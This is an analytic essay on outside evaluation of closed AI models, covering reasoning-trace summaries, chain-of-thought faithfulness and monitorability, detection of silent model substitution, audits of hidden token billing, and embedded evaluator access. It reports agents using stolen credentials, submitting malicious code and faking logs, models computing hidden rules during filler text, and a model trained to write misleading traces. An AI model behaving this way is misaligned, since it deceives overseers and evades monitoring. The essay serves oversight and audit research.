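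The sample is small, and Panfilov and colleagues chose these examples because something had gone wrong, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. They do show that a summary can be fluent and still omit what an evaluator is looking for. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) also argue that summaries may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, but they did not measure this.

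METR had a similar problem with summaries it commissioned itself. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were too long for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private repository, with a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing. METR could correct the summary by checking the raw trace, but an ordinary API customer has only the summary.

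The following example is constructed. A model has to calculate an invoice from a folder that also contains an administrator's password.

| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Raw trace | "14 units at €36 is €504. Less 10% is €453.60. There's an admin password in this folder. Nobody leaves one lying around like that, so this is probably a test of whether I'll use it. Better to report it. Total €453.60." |
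| Summary | "I multiplied 14 units by €36 to get €504 and took off the 10% discount, which gives €453.60. I also noticed a password in the folder and will report it." |

The summary has the right calculation and action, so an evaluator who reads it would probably credit the model with handling the password responsibly. But the trace raises the possibility that the model would have used the password if the folder had looked more realistic.

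*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an experiment by Algaba and colleagues on predicting whether a model's answer is correct. How much a summary or a trace helped varied substantially with the strength of the reader and with whether the reader could see the prompt.

### Why summaries cannot support counts

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model suspects a test, and 20 of 1,000 summaries mention it. Let p be the share of traces that contain such a remark, m the share of those remarks that the summaries omit, and a the share of the other summaries that mention a suspicion the trace did not contain. The share of summaries that mention a suspicion is then

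q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a

If the summaries never invent a suspicion, a is zero and p = q / (1 − m). With q at 2%, the true rate depends almost entirely on m:

| Share of remarks omitted | True share of traces with the remark |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 95% | 40% |

Invented remarks cause errors in the other direction. If 1% of the summaries wrongly mention a suspicion, about half of the 20 mentions are false.

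Comparisons between models have the same problem. Suppose two models each express suspicion in 10% of their traces. If the first company's summaries omit 70% of these remarks and the second company's omit 90%, suspicion will appear in 3% of the first model's summaries and 1% of the second's, so the first model will seem three times as suspicious. A provider can also change its summarizer between releases, which could look like a change in the model. Comparing two versions of a prompt on the same model is safer, if the change in prompt doesn't make the traces much longer or shorter.

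Nobody outside the companies can measure m well. Of the nine summaries of Opus traces that began with the answer, one left out the cue. That gives a rough estimate of 11% for one kind of remark, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 48%. We could also infer little from it about remarks on other subjects. A provider could estimate m much better from its own records. If 2% of traces mention a test, a random sample of 5,000 would contain about 100 such remarks, enough to estimate an omission rate of 50% with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The provider could then publish the rate and keep the traces private.

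### Whether the trace shows the real reasoning

Even a complete trace may not show how the model reached its answer. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* by adding hints to questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, which showed that the hint had influenced it, the trace often didn't mention the hint.

A later experiment on open-weight models gives both sides some support, because it found the traces incomplete but far more informative than the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave models misleading hints and checked whether the trace and the answer acknowledged them. A reader with only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint's influence, and over 90% of them for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. In 11.8% of cases, neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged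 the hint.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, showed in July 2026 that models can also do useful work while the visible text contains nothing relevant. They turned reasoning off and put filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any of them. They tested 13 models on three tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, evaluating nested arithmetic expressions and counting variables in short programs. These are some of the results:

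| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, with filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

Baherwani and colleagues put the largest gain at 13 points. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but that figure is unreliable. The researchers could not prefill the model's reply through the API, and the model often wrote out its reasoning despite being told not to. They discarded those replies, which may have left mostly easier problems.

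The filler also helped with a hidden task. The researchers told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to write "N/A" if the product was odd. When the product was odd, the model followed the rule 33.5% of the time without filler and 44.5% with it. When the product was even, it multiplied just as accurately with filler as without. Someone reading the output would see only a list of numbers, with no mention of the rule.

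It is less clear what the model does during the filler. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from drawing on any earlier text, including the question, in one open-weight model, Qwen3-235B. Accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 60.9% with ordinary filler and 57.3% without filler, so some of the gain must come from something other than working on the question during the filler. They also say they did not show a model evading a monitor in a realistic situation.

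### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model can keep only simple reasoning out of its trace. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, 94 in Qwen3-235B, which limits how many sequential steps it can take before producing the next token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it continue from there, so a long chain of dependent steps should leave a written record. Baherwani and colleagues report some evidence for this. Without written reasoning, most models could multiply three-digit numbers more than 90% of the time, but even the leading models could not multiply five-digit numbers. Filler also improved results much less than written reasoning did. With a harder hidden rule, which depended on the product's remainder after division by 3, Opus 4.5's success rate rose only from 8.7% to 10.0% with filler, which was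 not a significant change.

Experiments with hints point the same way. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared a classifier that reads a model's internal activity with AI monitors that read traces. The monitors could detect reliance on a hint as well as the classifier could when that reliance produced a mismatch between the working and the answer, as in maths. If the working leads to 42 and the model answers 45, a reader can tell that the answer came from elsewhere. A factual question may involve no working that could conflict with the answer.

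The Hugging Face attack also supports the reply. The agents worked for days on projects with many steps, and they discussed cheating openly in their traces even while they tried to fake their logs. Evaluators worry most about this kind of behaviour, and it is much harder to do without writing out the reasoning than a multiplication is. The evidence is biased, though, because investigators can't count the plans that agents never wrote down.

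Models also seem increasingly able to solve problems without written reasoning. GPT-5.2 solved 33.2% of the four-digit multiplications without reasoning or filler, and GPT-5.5 solved 98.5%. Both figures may have the same selection problem as Opus 4.6's, but the difference between them is very large. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so evaluators should not assume that a task that needed written reasoning for last year's models still needs it.

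Researchers disagree about how reliably evaluators can monitor reasoning traces even on hard tasks, as the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows. One reason is that a reader may not understand the trace. Li and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the reference answers and had them judge other models' analyses of security flaws in code. On 59 analyses by one model, the judges' overall verdict was right 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common verdict would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, the judges marked only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. All three judges accepted one analysis that described an impossible overflow and that two human reviewers rejected.

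Training can also make a trace misleading. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for answering correctly while writing traces that would lead another model to the wrong answer. It learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait", add false reasoning that ended in a wrong conclusion, and finally give the right answer. A company that wanted to stop competitors from learning from its traces might be tempted to train for something similar, but its own monitors would then read false reasoning too. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces. Outsiders can't verify this from the traces.

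### What each kind of access supports

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim based on a model's reasoning should state which text they examined and which steps of the argument they tested or only assumed. For a closed model, that leads to roughly these limits:

| What the evaluator has | What they can claim | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The model wrote that it suspected a test, and did so in a certain share of runs | That the suspicion changed its behaviour, or that it suspected nothing when the trace doesn't mention it |
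| Summary | The trace of a particular run probably contained such a remark | How often the remark occurs, or that a trace did not contain it |
| No trace | The model behaves differently when the evaluator changes the task | What the model considered before it acted |

A raw trace is better evidence that something happened than that it didn't. A written plan to cheat, followed by the cheating it describes, is convincing even if the trace omits other influences. A trace with no sign of cheating is weaker evidence that the model didn't cheat, especially on a task it could do without writing anything down. Evaluators who count cases in raw traces also need to correct for those the reader misses. For example, METR's monitor would have missed about a fifth of its artificial examples.

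Summaries are still useful for finding leads. If a summary mentions a test, the evaluator can rerun the task with more realistic details and see whether the behaviour changes. This experiment needs only the model's actions, so it also works when the API returns no reasoning. If the model reports the password in the artificial folder and uses it in the realistic one, the evaluator has found a serious problem. Without the trace, they still can't tell whether the model recognised the test or responded to another difference between the folders.

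## Verifying which model answered and how many tokens it used

If a provider changes the model during a benchmark test, the score describes a mixture of models, and a repeat of the test a month later may measure something different. Customers have little chance of noticing the change, because the provider's own software fills in the model name in each response. Different answers to the same question don't prove that the model changed either, since an unchanged model's answers also vary from one request to the next.

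Providers can make such changes by accident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, write that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right and a faulty version gets 60%. If 16% of requests reach the faulty version, the score falls to 76.8%. The standard error on a 500-question benchmark is about 1.8 points, so an evaluator could easily attribute the drop to chance.

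Unofficial resellers are a bigger risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) linked 187 academic papers to 17 "shadow APIs", services that claim to pass requests on to official models. In tests of three of these services, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered only about 37% of the questions in MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, compared with 83.82% through Google's API. The researchers also tried to use outputs to identify the models behind 24 endpoints (each a single model sold by one provider), and 11 did not match the advertised model.

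### Tracking log-probabilities

Log-probabilities make silent changes much easier to detect. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the prompt "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the top-k list. The prompt doesn't need to relate to the change they are looking for, because further training usually alters all of a model's weights and so slightly shifts its predictions on almost any text.

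The evaluator can't simply check whether log-probabilities match yesterday's, because they fluctuate between identical requests. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Servers process customers' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on traffic, can change how the hardware groups its additions. Successive requests may also go to different processors.

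The method therefore compares averages over two periods. Let ā_i be the average log-probability of token i over the N requests in a period, and let n be the number of different tokens that appear in any of the lists. The test statistic is

S = (1/n) × Σ_i |ā_i(first period) − ā_i(second period)|

If a token is missing from one of the lists, the method assigns it the lowest log-probability on that list, since its true value cannot be higher. Here is an example with three tokens:

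| Token | Average, first period | Average, second period | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "noon" | −0.41 | −0.48 | 0.07 |
| "six" | −1.41 | −1.27 | 0.14 |
| "dawn" | −2.41 | −2.30 | 0.11 |

S is about 0.11. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a value that large. The software pools the responses from both periods, splits them at random into two groups of N, computes S, and repeats this many times. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give 0.11 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and the evaluator concludes that something has changed.

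### How well it works

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They made each version by training a model further, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise. They also compared the method with two text-only methods, one based on samples of the model's writing and the other on its accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU.

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
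|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Small benchmark | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Comparing sampled text | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the overall score alone doesn't prove that tracking detects more than the small benchmark. Tracking has a clearer advantage on small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of a thousandth of a model's weights, while the benchmark needed about a sixteenth to be deleted and the text comparison needed half.

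The cost is low because the requests are small, averaging about 1.4 tokens of input and one of output. At the prices the researchers used for GPT-4.1, $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, each request costs $0.0000162, so sending one every hour for a year costs about 14 cents. The tests in the table used ten responses from each side, so an evaluator sending one request an hour would need about ten hours after a change to collect as many.

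They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. They found no suspected changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

Nobody confirmed any of the 37 changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Some changes may have been harmless. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. Log-probability tracking is best used to decide when to rerun a proper benchmark.

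Most endpoints do not allow even this. When the researchers surveyed OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, it listed 813 endpoints. Of the 710 that gave a valid reply, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. The most capable closed models now return none. An evaluator could probably track GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, but would miss a change that affects only how it reasons.

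### Detecting changes from text alone

The 2026 paper on change detection introduces a method called B3IT, which needs only the first token of each reply. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the logits breaks the tie. Suppose the top two logits are 5.01 and 5.00, and a change to the model raises the first to 5.05. If we ignore all other tokens, the probability of the first one changes as follows:

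| Temperature | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 51.2% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 99.3% |

At a temperature of 1, an evaluator would need thousands of replies to notice the difference. At 0.01, a few dozen are enough.

Such prompts are surprisingly easy to find. The software sends very short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. Rounding produces exact ties, which in theory should almost never happen, and the fluctuation between identical requests then determines which answer comes back. The method therefore relies partly on the same noise that complicates log-probability tracking.

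B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, and hourly monitoring with it cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67. In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 inexpensive endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Hourly checks would have cost $0.52 per endpoint per year.

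B3IT fails when the API hides the reasoning trace, because evaluators then can't see the first token the model generates. This happened with two endpoints for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on Amazon's cloud service. B3IT also needs a low temperature, which customers can't set on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so evaluators can't use it in its published form on either model.

### Identifying the substitute

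Change detection can show that a service has changed, but not which model it now runs. To identify the model, an evaluator needs samples from known models for comparison. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, a method that asks a model for random digits or short random strings. Language models are poor at producing random output, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits. A classifier learns these biases from the replies of known models. It distinguished models within the Qwen3 family with an AUROC of 0.99.

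IRIS can also estimate how often a reseller swaps in a cheaper model, if the evaluator has samples of that model. Let α be the share of the genuine model's replies that look atypical for it, q the share of the substitute's replies that do, and f the share observed at the reseller. The fraction of requests that went to the substitute is then about

ε = (f − α) / (q − α)

If α is 5%, q is 60% and f is 21.5%, the reseller sent about 30% of the requests to the other model. For pairs of models that were different enough to tell apart, IRIS caught substitution at this rate 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests.

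It also found differences in 14 of 15 comparisons between two providers selling the same model. Zhang and colleagues attribute these to ordinary engineering choices, such as storing the weights with fewer digits to save money. A mismatch with the official service therefore doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model. Evaluators who publish a score should name the provider as well as the model.

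IRIS needs neither log-probabilities nor a visible trace, so it is a better candidate than B3IT for the leading closed models. But it requires a trusted reference. An evaluator testing a reseller can use OpenAI's own API as the reference, but the only reference for OpenAI's API is its own past behaviour. If OpenAI had served a different model from the one it advertised since the first day, the comparison would not detect it.

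### A bill for unseen tokens

Customers have even less information for checking the bill. In OpenAI's example response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, the output costs about 1.19 cents. Customers can count the visible tokens, which account for 0.16 cents, but they have to trust the provider's token count for the other 86% of the charge.

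If the provider overstated the reasoning by 30%, the count would rise from 1,024 to 1,331 tokens and the output charge by 26%, but the answer would be the same. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes false counts harder to detect than a swapped model, which at least affects the text. Besides raising an evaluator's bill, a false count would spoil any comparison of how much reasoning two models need for the same problems.

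Even when the text is visible, a customer's token count can differ from an honest bill because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. "Noon", for example, might be a single token or "no" followed by "on". *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a statistical test for detecting providers that misreport token counts. The test flags a dishonest provider after about 70 queries, but the auditor needs access to the model itself.

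### Predicting the length of the trace

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, try to check the count from outside. Their system, PALACE, trains a small language model to read a question and its answer and predict how many reasoning tokens came between them. A large gap between the prediction and the bill is grounds for suspicion. These are the results for a version with 1.5 billion weights, tested on data whose traces are public:

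| Subject | Predictions within 33% of the true count | Average error | Error in the total over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.4% | 18.4% | 4.8% |
| Maths | 63.8% | 36.5% | 6.7% |
| Coding | 58.4% | 48.5% | 7.8% |
| Medicine | 59.7% | 33.6% | 16.7% |

A single prediction is nearly useless as evidence. In coding, a customer who complained whenever the bill differed from the prediction by more than a third would wrongly accuse an honest provider four times in ten. Totals over many questions are much more reliable, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. But a 5% overcharge would still be too small to distinguish from prediction error in every subject except perhaps the general questions.

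PALACE also asks providers for something they are unlikely to give: sample questions with full reasoning traces from their own models.

### Committing to the hidden tokens

A provider can also commit to its reasoning trace without revealing it. In *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the provider converts each reasoning token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning. It then applies a hash function to each embedding, which produces a short code that is practically impossible to forge. It hashes these codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one code, the root, is left. The provider gives the root to an independent auditor.

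With four tokens, the provider combines codes 1 and 2 into one code and codes 3 and 4 into another, then combines those two into the root. To check token 3, the auditor asks for its embedding, code 4, and the combined code for tokens 1 and 2, and recomputes the root. If the result doesn't match the provider's root, the provider has changed something. For the 1,024 reasoning tokens in OpenAI's example, each check needs only ten codes, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10.

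The root fixes the list of tokens but can't show that the model wrote them, so CoIn also uses small classifiers to check whether the sampled tokens fit the surrounding reasoning and whether the reasoning fits the answer. It detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were fake. The provider has to compute embeddings for its hidden tokens, build the tree, answer the auditor's requests, and disclose up to 40% of the embeddings and 4% of the tokens.

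A deeper weakness of both CoIn and PALACE is that they rely on evidence supplied by the provider. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest provider could pass both audits while substantially overstating its token counts. The published detection rates therefore apply only to the kinds of cheating the audits' developers tested, and a determined provider could evade detection more often.

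Newer proposals tie the count to the computation itself. In IMMACULATE, the provider publishes a commitment to its model. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, and the provider must then prove that the committed model produced the replies, within the normal fluctuation of the logits. The provider doesn't have to prove every reply. If it cheats on a share α of requests and the audit catches a share d of the dishonest replies it examines, the number of audits needed to catch it with 95% probability is

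N = log(0.05) / log(1 − αd)

If α is 10% and d is 1%, N is about 3,000, which is tiny for a service that handles billions of requests. Guo and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 1% in their prototype.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a system for auditing bills that pass through several companies. The customer's software, the reseller and the provider sign a record of each call, so that an auditor can find double-charged or missing calls. With signed receipts, the service ran at 94% to 107% of its normal speed. But a signature only shows who reported a token count. To show that the count is right, the provider must also run the model in secure hardware that certifies its work, or produce a cryptographic proof later.

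Both systems would give much stronger assurance than a prediction from outside, but they work only if the provider builds them into its service. A provider that customers already trust has little commercial reason to do so.

### Evidence of overcharging

None of these studies documents a case of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google overcounting reasoning tokens. They show that a provider could do so without customers being able to tell. The lack of a known case is weak evidence of honesty, since outsiders have had no reliable way to find one.

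There is some direct evidence about resellers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared what ten resellers charged with the amounts implied by their own published prices and reported token counts. For GPT-4o, eight charged the right amount, one charged 7.6% too much and one 62.8% too much. The overcharging could be a billing error rather than fraud. The study also found signs of model substitution. A classifier recognised 97% of replies from OpenAI's API as GPT-5, but only 13% of the replies one reseller sold as GPT-5.

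A reseller could also count tokens honestly but make the model write more than necessary. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, test for this by sending each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request encouraging a longer answer. If the service is already padding its answers, the request should make little difference to their length. They flagged 7 of 15 third-party services, but say this does not prove deliberate manipulation.

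Their results also call for caution because all seven flagged services were among the 11 that advertised newer OpenAI models, while none of the four that advertised GPT-4o mini was flagged. The researchers calibrated the test on open-weight models, so the newer OpenAI models may simply respond less to a request for length. Running the same test on OpenAI's own API would help settle this. The test covers only visible text, so it cannot show whether a provider is padding the hidden reasoning.

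## Special access for selected evaluators, and open-weight models for the rest

Providers show some outsiders what they withhold from customers. In early 2026, METR read raw reasoning traces from four companies' strongest internal models, and that autumn Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices. Researchers without this access can study open-weight models instead, but those models are weaker than the best closed ones and may behave differently.

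The case for deeper access predates these arrangements. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will find some failures but have trouble explaining them or ruling out others. They wanted auditors to have access to a model's weights and internal activity, along with its documentation, training data and the developer's test results.

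### Early copies and raw traces

OpenAI has let outside evaluators test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. For o3, a reasoning model from 2025, OpenAI gave assessors early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during development) as well as the final release candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). But an early checkpoint that returns only text leaves evaluators with the same problems as the public API.

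In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning traces. All four companies can therefore give an outside evaluator full traces when they choose to.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from the non-profit METR had started work. Anthropic is also working with the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

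METR's six-person team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. That access presumably includes raw traces, since METR had them in the spring. The team can see token probabilities only if those tools show them. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff.

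METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

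METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large report, came out under broader terms that gave Anthropic the right to redact any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

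### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access, but the programme's terms are much narrower.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has given the most detailed description of its access conditions, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a few models, at least one of them internal, and read their raw traces. They can also examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment and describes the arrangement as "not comparable" to employee-like access.

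Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. One of the four questions in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its training or controls. It's hard to see how anyone could answer that from summaries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the access it will give Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table combines these descriptions with the terms at Anthropic:

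| Evaluator | Access | Raw traces | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of the company's risk assessors | Presumably | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, some training data, monitoring systems | Probably, given the question about reasoning | Not listed |
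| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Probably, as part of those records | Not listed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Not listed | Not listed, but Goodfire could compute them from the last layer |

An evaluator with a checkpoint and suitable tools may be able to get token probabilities even if no agreement mentions them. But the announced projects study misbehaviour and the systems meant to catch it, not contamination, calibration or likelihood scoring, so the new access does little to help with the measurements that need token probabilities.

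OpenAI's assessors can publish too, within limits. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so this rule keeps some of the most relevant results from the public. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

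Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Anything Apollo learns in conversation with employees stays out of the reports unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, a principle it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

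### Governments and ordinary customers

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes on testing for key risks. Anthropic also works with the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, on the safety and security of its models. It is unclear from these statements whether the institutes receive raw traces or token probabilities.

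Lawmakers who ask for withheld evidence may not get it. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not share the unredacted version or the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, 2026).

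The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined. Its safety chapter covers only models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Once such a model is on the market, signatories are to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, including any chains of thought from either.

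This promise is stronger than anything in the public APIs, but the access it lists does not include token probabilities. The provider also selects the evaluators itself, using criteria it publishes, and it need not give this access for a model that counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits the companies that signed it to work with external auditors or evaluators, but it is voluntary.

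Some customers may be able to negotiate access to the full reasoning traces. Amazon, which resells Claude through its cloud service, said in its Claude 4 documentation that customers could ask for this access. That offer may not apply to Claude Fable 5.2, and a private contract would not help anyone else check the results.

### What the arrangement gains and costs

Anthropic defends selected access by saying that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators who see the evidence privately can publish "reasoned conclusions" about it. This is a reasonable compromise for raw traces, since a thousand of them can noticeably improve a competitor's model, and METR could not have investigated the Hugging Face attack without access to raw traces.

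Critics object to how much control the provider keeps. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is socially too close to the industry, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges suggests that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

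METR has since disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A captured evaluator could easily have kept quiet about this. The objection about authority still stands, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

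The researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) were more concerned with what assessors could find. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

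Even with unlimited access, evaluators would face a more basic problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Accountants check a company's books against rules that other accountants know, but AI evaluators often have to invent their methods as well as apply them. Other researchers can't improve those methods if they never see the evidence. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face similarly said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

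White writes in the letter to Byrne, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." White calls this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Readers can't tell from one evaluator's report how reliable its count is. Providers could help, without publishing any traces, by letting a second evaluator search the same ones separately. Suppose each searches 1,000 traces for signs that the model suspects a test. The first finds 40, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%, so if the two work independently, the second finds about 60% of all cases. The true total is then about 30 / 0.6, or 50. Together they found 46, so they probably missed about four. If both tend to miss the same subtle remarks, the true total is higher.

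### Running the evaluator's code on the provider's servers

Many of the lost measurements need token probabilities only as an intermediate step. An evaluator could send the provider a scoring program and a test, have the provider run both on its servers, and get back only the result. Casper and colleagues suggested a version of this for more intrusive tools, which auditors could run through an API without having the model's weights.

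The order test for contamination would suit this arrangement. The provider would return only the number of random orders that were more likely than the published one, which is all the evaluator needs to calculate the p-value. With 99 random orders, the reply would be a whole number from 0 to 99, which carries less than 7 bits of information.

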